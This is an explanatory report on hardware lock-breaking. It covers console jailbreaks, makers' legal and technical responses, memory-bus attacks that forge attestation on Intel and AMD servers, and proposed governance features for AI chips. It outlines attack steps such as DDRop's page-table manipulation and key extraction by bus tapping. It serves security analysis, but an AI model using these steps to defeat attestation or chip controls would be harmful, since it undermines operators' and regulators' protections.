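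Developer mode also cannot explain the early years, since Microsoft opened it to the public only in 2016. Design probably explains why the attackers who tried did not get further, and weak motive may explain why so few tried a hardware attack. The two are hard to separate because good design also weakens the motive. For example, once Microsoft turned on the voltage detectors, a hacker who spent two years on the boot ROM could expect to open only consoles from the first year or so of production.

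### The PlayStation 5's boot keys

The PlayStation 5's boot ROM decrypts the bootloader with keys fixed in the main chip. Someone published these keys on 31 December 2025, and they quickly spread through forums and hackers' wikis, according to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped*. Consoles share these keys, and Sony can change them only by making new chips. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that hackers could use the keys to decrypt the official bootloader and study how the console starts.

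The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026) went further and claimed that anyone with the keys could sign a bootloader that the console would accept. This is almost certainly wrong, because the published keys decrypt software, and signing it takes a private key that the console does not contain. In 2007, Xbox 360 hackers could likewise decrypt an early boot program with a shared key but could not sign a changed one.

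The distinction between reading software and forging it disappears if the maker uses no public-key signatures. On the PlayStation 4's southbridge, the same kind of key was enough to do both. But a Hacker News discussion of the leak quotes a console hacker who said the published values alone would not break a PlayStation 5, because an attacker would also need data from the console's fuses or a bug in the boot ROM. The hacker also said that photographing the fuses would not help, because Sony had scrambled their contents.

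Being able to read the bootloader is still useful. Hackers found the Wii's faulty signature check and the PlayStation 3's repeated random number after they had decrypted the software.

How the keys got out is uncertain. Every console contains them, so nobody needed to steal them from Sony, though many headlines called it a leak. In gloxkiqcza's *Sony PS5 ROM keys leaked* (2026), another Hacker News thread, a commenter called bri3d says that attackers glitched the chip into a test mode. This mode skipped the usual checks and loaded code from an external memory chip, which the attackers imitated with their own equipment. The account is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. These may not have been the first PlayStation 5 keys to come out. In 2021, according to Packet Storm's *Hacking Group Claims It Found Encryption Keys Needed To Unlock PS5*, fail0verflow said it had keys "obtained from software".

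Sony could have put several sets of keys in each chip and switched to a new set after a leak. Commenters on Hacker News doubted that this would help, since an attacker who can extract one set can usually extract the others. This happened with the Vita, where Lu recovered even the keys Sony had held back for later use.

### The PlayStation 5 jailbreaks of 2026

The attack that reached ordinary PlayStation 5 owners in 2026 used mistakes in the system software, not the boot keys. A hacker called Jordy found two use-after-free bugs, in which a program gives up a block of memory but keeps using it. An attacker can then fill the block with other data. Hotz had created a similar fault on the PlayStation 3 with an electrical pulse.

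Jordy reported the bugs through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for software makers, but someone else had already reported them. Jordy received no reward and announced that the attack would become public, according to Parreno (2026) in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*.

The jailbreak was out by 29 September, Harper (2026) reported in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice*. It covered system versions 7.00 to 13.60 and let owners of the standard and Pro models run copied games, according to Barr (2026) in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*. By mid-October hackers also had an exploit for the hypervisor in version 13.60, which could make Linux easier to run, Matteo (2026) reported in *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif*.

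Sony could fix these bugs with updates, but each fix lasted only briefly. On 19 October, a hacker called Gezine posted a video that appeared to show a hacked console running version 14.10. According to Antipov (2026), *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*, that version had lasted less than three weeks, though hackers could not yet extract protected game files from it. Sony released version 14.20 two days after the video.

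Sony also paid $50,000 to a hacker named Jordy, who had used AI to find a bug in the PlayStation 5's hypervisor and reported it, according to CriticalPixel's *Sony Pays $50,000 for PS5 Hypervisor Bug, Homebrew Fumes* (2026). The bug might otherwise have become public, and other hackers were angry because they had hoped to use it to run Linux alongside Sony's own system.

Hackers had not broken into the Xbox Series X and S, Microsoft's current consoles, by late October. Barr's *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (2026) attributes this to motive, arguing that work on the PlayStation 5 sped up after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028, whereas Microsoft was letting owners convert their discs into digital licences. The timing fits, but AI tools were improving over the same months, and the Series consoles have newer protection against glitches than the 2013 Xbox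 One.

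## How makers answered after a lock was broken, 2001–2026

Since 2001, console makers have responded to broken locks by updating software, redesigning chips, blocking consoles from online services, and taking people to court. Some of these responses stopped a lock-breaking technique from working on at least some consoles, while others only penalized its use or made it riskier to sell.

### Chasing the font flaw

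In 2003 the Xbox Linux Project released a way to unlock an Xbox permanently without a modchip. The owner copied a doctored save file onto the console and loaded it in the game *MechAssault*, which had a bug in how it read saved games. Microsoft ran games with the same privileges as the kernel, probably to make them faster, so the code in the save file controlled the whole machine, including the hard disk.

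To avoid repeating this at every start, the project looked for a weakness in what was already on the disk and found one in the Dashboard, the menu program that runs when no game is in the drive. Microsoft had signed the Dashboard, which checked the hash of every data file it loaded except two font files, and the code that read those fonts had a bug. With altered fonts on the disk, the Dashboard crashed at every start and ran the hackers' code. That code loaded the Dashboard again with good fonts and a menu entry reading "Xbox Linux" instead of "Xbox Live".

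Microsoft tried to block this three times, as Steil recounts:

| Microsoft's reply | The hackers' way round it |
|---|---|
| Repaired the Dashboard, sent it out over Xbox Live and put it on new consoles | Copied the old Dashboard back onto the disk |
| Made the kernel in newer consoles refuse the old Dashboard | Took a Microsoft program for Xbox Live settings, which had the same bug, and renamed it so that the console started it as the Dashboard |
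| Made the kernel refuse that program too | Did the same with an update program from the disc of any Xbox Live game |

Microsoft could not block the update program, because Xbox Live games ran it every time they started. "We won," Steil wrote.

All three programs carried Microsoft signatures that stayed valid after the hackers found the bug, so Microsoft had to block each faulty program by listing it. Steil thought it should have found them all and blocked them at once. That would have saved some embarrassment, but the update program was on discs that people had already bought. Microsoft might have let the update program run from a game disc but not from the hard disk, an option Steil does not discuss.

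The Xbox Linux Project finished its first save-file attack in January 2003 but held it back until July. It offered to keep the flaws quiet if Microsoft would provide a way to run Linux, and says Microsoft refused to talk. This account comes from Steil, who led the project, so it gives only one side. The released version ran only programs signed by Microsoft or the project, so it was of little use to pirates.

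### Updates that cannot be undone

Nintendo did no better with the Wii. fail0verflow counted nine system updates in about three years, of which only one added a feature that owners might want and the rest mainly closed security holes. Despite these updates, the group's Homebrew Channel, which starts home-made software, had a million users in September 2010. That was about 1.4 per cent of the 73 million consoles sold, so most owners either did not know about it or did not care. The figure leaves out people who used only piracy modchips.

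Microsoft built fuses into the Xbox 360 to prevent the kind of downgrade that had defeated the company in 2003. The fuses counted updates and blocked all older software, so Microsoft did not need to list the faulty versions.

Such a counter would have blocked the first two Dashboard tricks. It would not have fixed the problem with the update program, because raising the count would have stopped games that needed that program from working. A counter is useful only when the maker can replace every old program that customers still rely on.

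The fuses on the Xbox 360 did delay hackers. Hackers never restored a burned fuse, but they got around the check twice, by guessing a hash in 2007 and by using a leftover factory setting in 2009. Microsoft blocked the old boot programs in the summer of 2009, and fully updated consoles then held out for about two years, until the reset glitch. The fuses didn't protect against the glitch because it did not need old software with a known bug.

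### New chips for new customers

A corrected chip protects only the consoles built with it, so it helps more if the maker introduces it early in the console's life.

Nintendo had sold 73 million Wiis by the end of 2010, about 30 million of them (41 per cent) before it released a corrected version. It was luckier with the Switch, having sold nearly 18 million by the end of March 2018, a month before Temkin published the USB flaw. Nintendo went on to sell more than 150 million, so perhaps one Switch in eight had the faulty ROM. A new chip would have come too late to help the 3DS much, because Nintendo had already sold over 60 million when hackers announced the flaw.

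Replacing a chip quickly can also go wrong, as it did with the version 1.1 Xbox, which hackers opened within weeks. Microsoft had more success with the Xbox One, where by the end of 2014 it had turned on circuits that detect voltage drops. This confined the glitch that Gaasedelen presented more than eleven years later to early consoles. No one had publicly broken the lock when Microsoft made the change, which suggests that makers gain more by improving chips routinely than by waiting for an attack. Even so, people can still look for early Xbox Ones and Switches that can be opened on the second-hand market.

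### Refusing service

The servers for online play are in the maker's hands, so the maker can ban any console it believes to be modified.

The best-known round of bans came in November 2009. Microsoft said it had removed a small percentage of Xbox Live's 20 million users for modifying their consoles. Press reports put the number between 600,000 and a million, or 3 to 5 per cent, but Microsoft did not confirm a figure.

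Banning a console from online play does not stop the modification technique from working. A banned Xbox 360 could still play copied games offline, and its owner could buy another one to play online. Owners could also try to hide a modification. Early models of the first Xbox had a 1 MB flash chip, and Microsoft used only 256 KB of it, so an owner could store altered software beside the original and fit a switch to choose between them.

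Makers can also require current software for new games and online play. Sony replaced the PlayStation 3's compromised keys in early 2011, and new games then required the newer system software. Owners who stayed on an old version to keep their home-made software lost online play and couldn't run a growing number of games. This worked fairly well until October 2012, when hackers published keys from an earlier stage of the start-up process, which made it possible to decrypt the newer software too. Owners of jailbroken PlayStation 5 consoles had a similar choice between updating and staying on an old version in autumn 2026.

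Nintendo can detect some copied games without finding any change to the console. The MIG Switch is a cartridge that holds copies of games and works in an unmodified Switch. But each genuine cartridge contains its own certificate, which the console can send to Nintendo's servers. If two consoles use the same certificate at once, somebody has probably copied the game. In June 2025, owners who had used a MIG Switch in the Switch 2 reported that Nintendo had cut their consoles off from its online services. At least one buyer of second-hand games also reported a ban, presumably because a previous owner had copied them.

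Bans work best on people who value the service. They do little to someone who wants a cheap Linux computer or only plays alone.

### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works or to distribute tools for doing so. The Entertainment Software Association, the games industry's trade body, defends both rules in *The role of copyright law in the video game industry*.

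Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt some kinds of bypassing. The current exemptions took effect in October 2024. Their text, on the US government's document site govinfo, is stricter about consoles than about most other consumer devices:

| Purpose | Other devices | Consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Running software of the owner's choice | Allowed on phones, tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers | No exemption |
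| Repair | Allowed on devices designed mainly for consumers | Optical drive only, and the owner must restore the protection afterwards |
| Good-faith security research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Preservation by libraries, archives and museums | Allowed for programs no longer on sale, with limited lending outside the building | Allowed for certain old games, which may not leave the building |
| Looking for misuse of open-source code | Allowed | No exemption |

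The research exemption covers work that mainly promotes the security or safety of the devices or their users, provided the researcher does not use the results in a way that helps people infringe copyright. A hacker who publishes a method for opening consoles might have trouble meeting that condition, since pirates can use the method too.

The repair exemption is also narrower than it looks. Huang (2012), in *Statement of Andrew “bunnie” Huang, PhD*, told the Copyright Office that makers give electronic IDs to hard disks, optical drives, controllers and memory cards, all of which wear out or get lost. The exemption now covers only the optical drive. An owner may bypass the Xbox's lock to replace a drive, but iFixit complains in *Repair Isn’t Piracy* that nobody may share the code for doing it. The Librarian has no power to exempt the distribution of tools, so an owner who is not a security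 engineer probably can't use the exemption.

The U.S. exemptions for breaking digital locks are unlikely to change much in 2027. The head of the U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every exemption except one for medical devices, which needs further evidence (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Renewals would last until October 2030. *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026) lists console unlocking only for preservation. People who want new or wider exemptions, including for repair, have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence.

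In 2005 the High Court of Australia ruled that PlayStation modchips did not break the law, because the console's disc check did not itself prevent anyone from copying a disc. Parliament amended the law the following year.

### Huang, Hotz and the owners who sued Sony

Microsoft never sued Huang, but one of its lawyers phoned him after he posted the contents of the Xbox's flash chip on his website, according to Steil. By Huang's later account, MIT's lawyers disowned his work, and he relied instead on the Electronic Frontier Foundation and on professors in the university's AI laboratory. The publisher Wiley then dropped his book *Hacking the Xbox* because it feared section 1201, and he sold copies himself until No Starch Press took it on. The law delayed publication but did not keep any of his findings secret.

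Sony responded more aggressively. In January 2011, days after fail0verflow's talk, George Hotz published a PlayStation 3 key that people could use to sign their own software. Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow, and a court temporarily barred Hotz from distributing the key. Hotz settled within three months. He admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent injunction against breaking into Sony's products, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation, up to a total of $250,000.

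Because the case was settled, no court decided whether publishing the key was illegal. The settlement kept one very capable person away from Sony's consoles, but the key stayed public because people had copied it all over the internet. In February, the Twitter account of a fictional executive from Sony's adverts had repeated it by mistake.

Sony was also sued, because its 2010 update stopped consoles from running Linux, a feature their owners had paid for. Fail0verflow had suspected that the removal broke European consumer law. The American class action lasted about eight years and was settled in 2018. Sony set up a fund of $3.75 million without admitting fault, and did not have to restore Linux. The class may have covered as many as ten million consoles, which would be less than 40 cents each before legal fees, though only owners who filed a claim could be paid. If removing an advertised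 feature costs this little, the prospect of a lawsuit probably won't deter a maker that thinks the feature endangers its lock.

### Prosecuting and suing the sellers

Legal action has worked better against businesses, which need a shop, a bank account and customers who can find them. In 2020 American prosecutors charged three men over Team Xecuter's modchips, which they said had brought in at least tens of millions of dollars. One of them, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty and in February 2022 received a 40-month prison sentence. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a civil suit. The other two, including the alleged leader, were not in American custody when the court sentenced Bowser.

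The case ended Team Xecuter's Switch business, but other manufacturers copied the modchip design. By 2023, hobbyists had also published free software that let a microcontroller board costing a few dollars do the same job.

Since 2024 Nintendo has pursued a wider range of targets:

| Result | Defendant | Activity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Tropic Haze | Yuzu, a program that plays Switch games on a PC | $2.4 million settlement, and the project closed |
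| September 2025 | Ryan Daly | Selling modified Switches and MIG devices | $2 million agreed judgment and a permanent injunction |
| September 2026 | James Williams | Running and promoting sites with copied Switch games, as Nintendo alleged | $4.5 million default judgment and a permanent injunction |
| September 2026 | An online seller in the Netherlands | Selling MIG devices | Court order to stop |

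The American cases all ended without a trial. Daly's began with a warning in March 2024, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wins $2 Million settlement against Switch modchip seller* (2025). He agreed to stop but carried on, so Nintendo sued him that July, and he defended himself without a lawyer. The injunction covers sales, and Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo secures $2 million settlement against Switch modder* reports that it also bars him from reverse engineering Nintendo's systems and from linking to related material. mxdwn Games adds that Nintendo may seize his MIG devices and websites. The injunction stops Daly from using the technique, but it binds only him and his business.

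Williams never answered the complaint, so the court did not test Nintendo's allegations. Nintendo named 30 games and asked for the legal maximum of $150,000 for each, or $4.5 million in total. Gamereactor's *A Permanent Injunction Follows Nintendo's $4.5 Million Judgment* (2026) says the judge found this estimate "not unrealistic" given the sales Nintendo may have lost. Williams had also been a leading moderator of a Reddit forum about Switch piracy. The injunction does not apply to the forum's roughly 190,000 members.

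Closing a project may achieve little once its code is public. Yuzu's developers stopped at once, and a rival program, Ryujinx, closed later in 2024 after Nintendo approached its main developer. But other people kept copies of both programs and continued to develop them under new names. The new projects probably lacked some of the most experienced developers, which may have slowed the work.

The Dutch case shows how easily a seller can be replaced. GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo wins legal battle against Mig Switch cards in the Netherlands* explains that the shop held no stock. It took orders through several websites aimed at European customers, and the goods shipped directly from Asia, mainly China. The District Court of The Hague found that the devices' main purpose was to get around Nintendo's protection and ordered the shop to stop offering them. The order did not apply to the manufacturer, and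 anyone willing to take the same legal risk can open a similar shop without buying stock in advance.

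## Bus taps on server processors, 2025–2026

Huang read the Xbox's key in 2002 by recording a bus that Microsoft had thought too fast to tap. In 2025 and 2026, university researchers attached home-made interposers to the memory of Intel and AMD servers. Unlike the Xbox, these servers encrypted the data on the bus, but the researchers still recovered secret keys and forged the reports that remote customers use to check that a server is safe.

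### Hiding a program from the machine's operator

A company that rents a cloud server normally has to trust the operator, because whoever runs a machine can read its memory. Confidential computing aims to remove that need. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, encrypts its memory and blocks the operator's software from reading it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a division of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel's SGX protects a single program or part of one, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the server with others.

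The customer also needs evidence that a distant machine really works this way, which attestation provides:

1. The processor hashes the customer's software as it loads.
2. It signs a report containing that hash and details of its own state, with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
3. The customer checks the signature and the hash, and only then sends any secrets.

Intel (2026) explains in a technical paper that data stay readable inside the chip and the processor encrypts them as it sends them to memory. It uses a method called AES-XTS, in which the ciphertext (encrypted data) depends only on the key, the data and the memory address. With the same key, writing the same data to the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext.

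Intel's earlier SGX for PCs avoided this by also using a version number that changed with every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the rule for such schemes as

ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(address, version)

The difference shows when a program writes 00, then FF, then 00 again at one address. The ciphertexts here are invented and only one byte long:

| | Write 00 | Write FF | Write 00 again |
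|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | 7C | D2 | 7C |
| Address and version number | 7C | 1F | 58 |

In the first row, anyone watching the bus can see that the first and third values match. An attacker can also put the old 7C back after the second write, and the processor will read 00 where it should read FF. In the second row, the same attack would make the processor combine the old 7C with E0, the key material for version 2, and get 9C, which matches neither value. A separate check would detect the change. Freshness is the guarantee that memory holds the latest value.

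### Keys recovered by listening

In 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the memory addresses that a protected program used (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). The processor did not encrypt addresses, so they could see which parts of memory the program read, but not the contents. An earlier estimate put the cost of equipment for this kind of recording at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) consider that a huge overestimate (*Poster*).

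In autumn 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported extracting the key behind Intel's SGX attestation from a server with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types then in wide use. Their WireTap attack used a listening device made from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

Later that October the team published TEE.fail, which did the same on newer DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000. It worked on recent Intel processors and on AMD's Zen 5. The team controlled the server, so it could slow the memory bus to a speed its old equipment could handle.

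The stolen Intel key was for ECDSA, the signature method that Sony misused on the PlayStation 3. To make a signature, the processor multiplies a public point by a fresh secret number. It saves time by looking up parts of the answer in a table. Chuang and colleagues worked out which ciphertext stood for each table entry, then used the ciphertexts seen by the tap to identify the entries the processor looked up. If the secret number were 407 and the program handled one digit at a time, the tap would show the ciphertexts for entries 4, 0 and 7. Someone who knows the secret number can calculate the private key from a single signature, whereas the PlayStation 3 hackers needed two.

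### One stolen key, any number of false reports

The team took the key from a server that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports about any software on any computer, protected or not.

Intel certifies a different key for each machine. The same defence stopped one Xbox 360's key from opening all the others, but it helps less with attestation, because a customer who accepts reports from any genuine Intel server will accept every report forged with one stolen key, at least until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key.

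Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker can extract Intel's attestation keys because the processor keeps them in main memory. On AMD's chip, Chuang and colleagues instead recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. OpenSSL always takes the same time to sign, which prevents timing attacks like the one on the Xbox 360 but does not hide repeated ciphertexts. AMD had added a feature that stops the operator's software from reading encrypted memory, but it did not stop someone from reading the data on the memory bus.

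Some customers' own designs made the attack more damaging. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, promises confidential transactions but shared one master key among all the machines that validated them, the same weakness as in the first Xbox. The team extracted a private key from one machine and used it to get the master key, which exposed the whole network's data.

The forged reports also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that do much of the world's AI work. The team took a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer, presented it as its own, and passed Nvidia's check while running its programs without any protection. It did not tap a GPU or extract a key from one. The software it tested evidently relied on the Intel processor's report to tie the GPU to the machine, and the team could put whatever it liked in that report.

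### Attacks that change what the processor reads

Battering RAM, which KU Leuven also announced in autumn 2025, used a device costing less than 50 euros. The device makes two addresses point to the same location in DDR4 memory, so a permitted request can reach protected data. Tmbinc had done much the same to the Wii with tweezers. A server's data are encrypted, unlike the Wii's, but an attacker can save the ciphertext and put it back later, and the processor will accept it.

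Intel's firmware checks for such double addresses when the server starts. That catches a faulty configuration, but an interposer can behave normally until the check ends.

DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which makes this trick impractical. In September 2026 De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, presented a device that makes chosen writes disappear instead. The old data stay in memory and still decrypt correctly. Hotz had caused the same kind of fault on the PlayStation 3, and the new attack on TDX, like his, targets the page tables that control access to memory:

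1. The operator's software asks Intel's trusted firmware to set up a new page table for a virtual machine that the attacker owns.
2. The firmware fills the table with empty entries, but the interposer drops those writes.
3. Data that the attacker left there earlier remain, and decrypt to entries of the attacker's choice.
4. The attacker's virtual machine can now reach any address in the server's memory.

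Hotz's pulse had worked only by luck, but this step of DDRop works every time.

The attacker can then load a virtual machine with a hidden back door and replace its recorded hash with that of trusted software. Intel's firmware signs the false hash, so the report is valid and the attacker never needs the key. In TDX's default mode, the researchers could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, and each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success. They then copied its memory in readable form and restored the original settings, leaving no sign in its attestation.

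| Attack | Memory | Protection it defeated | What the device did | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Redirected addresses | Under $50 |
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | SGX | Listened | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Listened | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Dropped writes | $159 |

Changing the traffic was cheaper than recording it, because a recorder has to capture fast signals and a simple switch does not. The $159 for DDRop is the price of parts per set when buying ten sets, and excludes research and assembly labour. All four attacks also require control of the server's software, which an owner already has but an outside burglar would lack.

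*Mior* (2026) describes a way to defeat SEV-SNP with software alone. The operator's software reroutes the traffic of AMD's security processor to a device it controls, so the security processor passes its start-up checks without setting up the memory protections. The operator can then read and change customers' memory or forge attestation reports.

### Why Intel gave up freshness

Intel gave its reasons in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which it first published in 2021. SGX on PCs protected a small amount of memory, up to 512 MB according to Chuang and colleagues, and Intel wanted to protect up to 1 TB on servers.

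With an 8-byte version number for every 64 bytes of data, 1 TB of memory needs 128 GB of version numbers. They cannot fit on the processor, and if they sit in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old number along with the old data. SGX on PCs therefore protected the numbers with more numbers, in a tree whose top level stayed on the chip. Each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory, so going from 512 MB to 1 TB, a 2,048-fold increase, takes four more levels. The processor may have to read every level each time it fetches data, though it can cache some of them.

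Intel dropped the tree, leaving only a small delay from encryption. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge in a table that the server version protects neither integrity nor freshness against hardware attacks. They add in a footnote that its encryption resists only an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not one who watches it while the data are changing. WireTap and TEE.fail exploited this weakness four years later.

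Huang had warned that encrypting the Xbox's bus would use more power, add delay and make errors more serious. By 2021 Intel accepted the overhead of encryption, but not that of an integrity tree. TDX has an optional mode that stores a short check value with each block of data, in memory meant for error correction, which makes the server less reliable. The check value does not include a version number, so an old block still matches its old check value. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, this mode prevents tampering with other customers' virtual machines but does not prevent false reports about the attacker's own.

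Intel did provide freshness on the link between two processors in one server. This requires much less overhead than it does for memory, because the data only pass through the link and the two ends can count messages instead of keeping a number for every block in memory.

The choice may be less stark in future chips. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes a design that protects against replayed data and ran about 10 per cent slower than AES-XTS in the authors' experiments. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change the encryption circuit in processors already in use, so those processors will not benefit.

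### When a guarded building is enough

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that these physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position on SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no plans for a fix. Intel advises running servers in physically secure places, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025).

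That is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company. The hospital mainly needs protection from other customers, hackers who break into the operator's software and staff who log in remotely. Guards and cameras can stop most people who might open a server, and the company would lose a lot of business if it tapped its customers' memory. Some risk remains from rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access, all of which De Meulemeester and colleagues mention.

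The position fails when the owner is the adversary. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it presents a valid attestation. Like the owner of a console, the owner of such a machine can open it in private and take as long as they need. Chuang and colleagues point out that these networks use the hardware to avoid trusting the operator, although the chip makers never promised protection against physical attacks. But the industry has encouraged the misunderstanding. According to Bertani, in *Confidential Computing*, a trade group called the Confidential Computing Consortium includes the platform's *owner* among the people it wants to keep out. The stated goal is to make an attack not worth the cost, which is harder to claim when the equipment costs $159.

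Since 2025, several networks have started checking where a machine is, or accepting only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel offers a certificate in which the organisation that owns a machine vouches for it, and Sakurai proposes one that also works with other makers' chips. The organisation signs the processor's unique number, and the customer compares it with the number in the attestation. This would stop someone with a stolen key from passing off a home computer as a cloud server. It cannot protect against the organisation itself, and Sakurai's design does not address attackers inside it.

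### Memory inside the chip package

All four interposers went between a processor and a removable memory module, but the main memory of a data-centre GPU can't be removed. The manufacturer stacks the memory chips and seals them in the same package as the processor, with more than a thousand data wires to each stack. An attacker would have to open the package and reach those tiny wires without breaking anything, which would take far more skill and money than the attacks on servers. Sony's stacked memory gave the PlayStation Vita similar protection.

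Lu still broke into the Vita by disturbing its power supply, and the same attack may work on a sealed GPU, which also needs a power supply. The GPU also sends data out of its package to other GPUs and to the server's main processor. Encryption and message counters can protect those links, as they do between Intel's processors. The main processor is harder to protect because it usually has ordinary memory modules, and TEE.fail defeated Nvidia's check without touching the GPU.

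Attackers can also target the package. Large processors usually sit face down, so the back of the silicon is the easiest side to reach with a laser or a fine probe. AMD is now building protection into the back of some of its silicon, according to Amir's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (2026). If a maker leaves the memory inside the package unencrypted, an attacker who reaches the wires can read the data directly, as Huang did on the Xbox.

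## Owners of AI chips compared with owners of consoles, 2024–2026

Since 2024, researchers and American lawmakers have proposed ways to check where an AI chip is, record what it has done, or stop it from working without permission. The owner would keep the chip in its own building and could attack it with the methods console hackers used. A large company or a state could spend far more on the attack than those hackers did, but the result would be harder to hide.

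The immediate reason for the proposals is smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### What the features would do

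| Feature | What it would do | Nearest equivalent on a console |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Give evidence of roughly where the chip is | None |
| Usage licence | Stop the chip unless someone keeps renewing its permit | Bans from online services, which leave the console working offline |
| Limit on linking | Let the chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others | None |
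| Attested record of use | Sign a statement of how much computing the chip has done, or with which data | The Xbox One's signed report on its software |

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from working unless the chip had current firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. Owners of hacked PlayStations could stay on an old system version with a known flaw, but an AI chip with outdated firmware would stop working.

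Researchers at RAND, another think tank, described the limit on linking in 2024. It would let a buyer use a small group of chips together but not combine many small purchases into a supercomputer.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) with international agreements in mind. An earlier outline, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), lists parts including counters that track the chip's work, a protected clock, and a processor that checks compliance and exchanges authenticated messages with the processors on other chips.

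Location verification can work by timing a chip's replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 2 milliseconds round trip came from at most about 200 km away. A radio link at the full speed of light would extend that limit to 300 km. The owner can only delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. The timing limits only how far away the key is, so if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device, that device can answer while the chip is somewhere else.

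As evidence that such features are practical, CNAS cites iPhones that refuse unauthorised apps, Google's checks on its own servers, and PC games that use a security chip against cheats. In a second paper, from December, CNAS (2024) gives the same examples and adds defence products. The summary of the January report does not mention consoles, although they are a closer match for AI chips than Google's servers, which belong to the company that checks them. The iPhone is also a better comparison than the servers. Hackers broke the first iPhone in 11 days, according to Steil's table, but later models have much stronger protection.

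### What the proposals say about physical attack

CNAS warned that commercial versions of these features are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection. It suggested starting with firmware updates, then adding tamper evidence, which reveals physical interference afterwards, and later full tamper-proofing.

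The same CNAS report relied on trusted execution environments for its records of use and said a verifier could trust what those environments reported. In 2025 university researchers forged reports from these environments on Intel servers, using less than $1,000 of equipment. CNAS had said the technology needed hardening, so the forgery does not contradict its argument, but it shows how much work remained nearly two years later.

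The FlexHEG outline calls for a chip that detects physical interference and disables itself. It suggests an active mesh, a web of fine wires around the protected parts that triggers a response when someone cuts it. The clock would need protection too, since an owner who could stop it might keep an expired licence valid.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that firmware locks could have a single point of failure that a skilled attacker can disturb, a weakness hackers exploited on several consoles. The paper therefore proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks for a current authorisation. At the Xbox One's odds of about 1 in 100 per glitch, an attacker who had to defeat ten independent checks in the same start would succeed once in 100^10, or 10^20, tries. This calculation holds only if the checks are independent. If all the blocks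 rely on the same start-up code, or accept authorisations signed with the same private key, an attacker needs to defeat only that code or obtain that key. The paper mentions requiring several parties to jointly approve an authorisation, which would make the theft of a single key less serious.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges. So proponents of these mechanisms generally accept that current chips could not withstand a determined owner. They disagree with sceptics about whether better chips could, and about how much protection is enough.

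### The Chip Security Act

The bill closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, is much more modest. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the move a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

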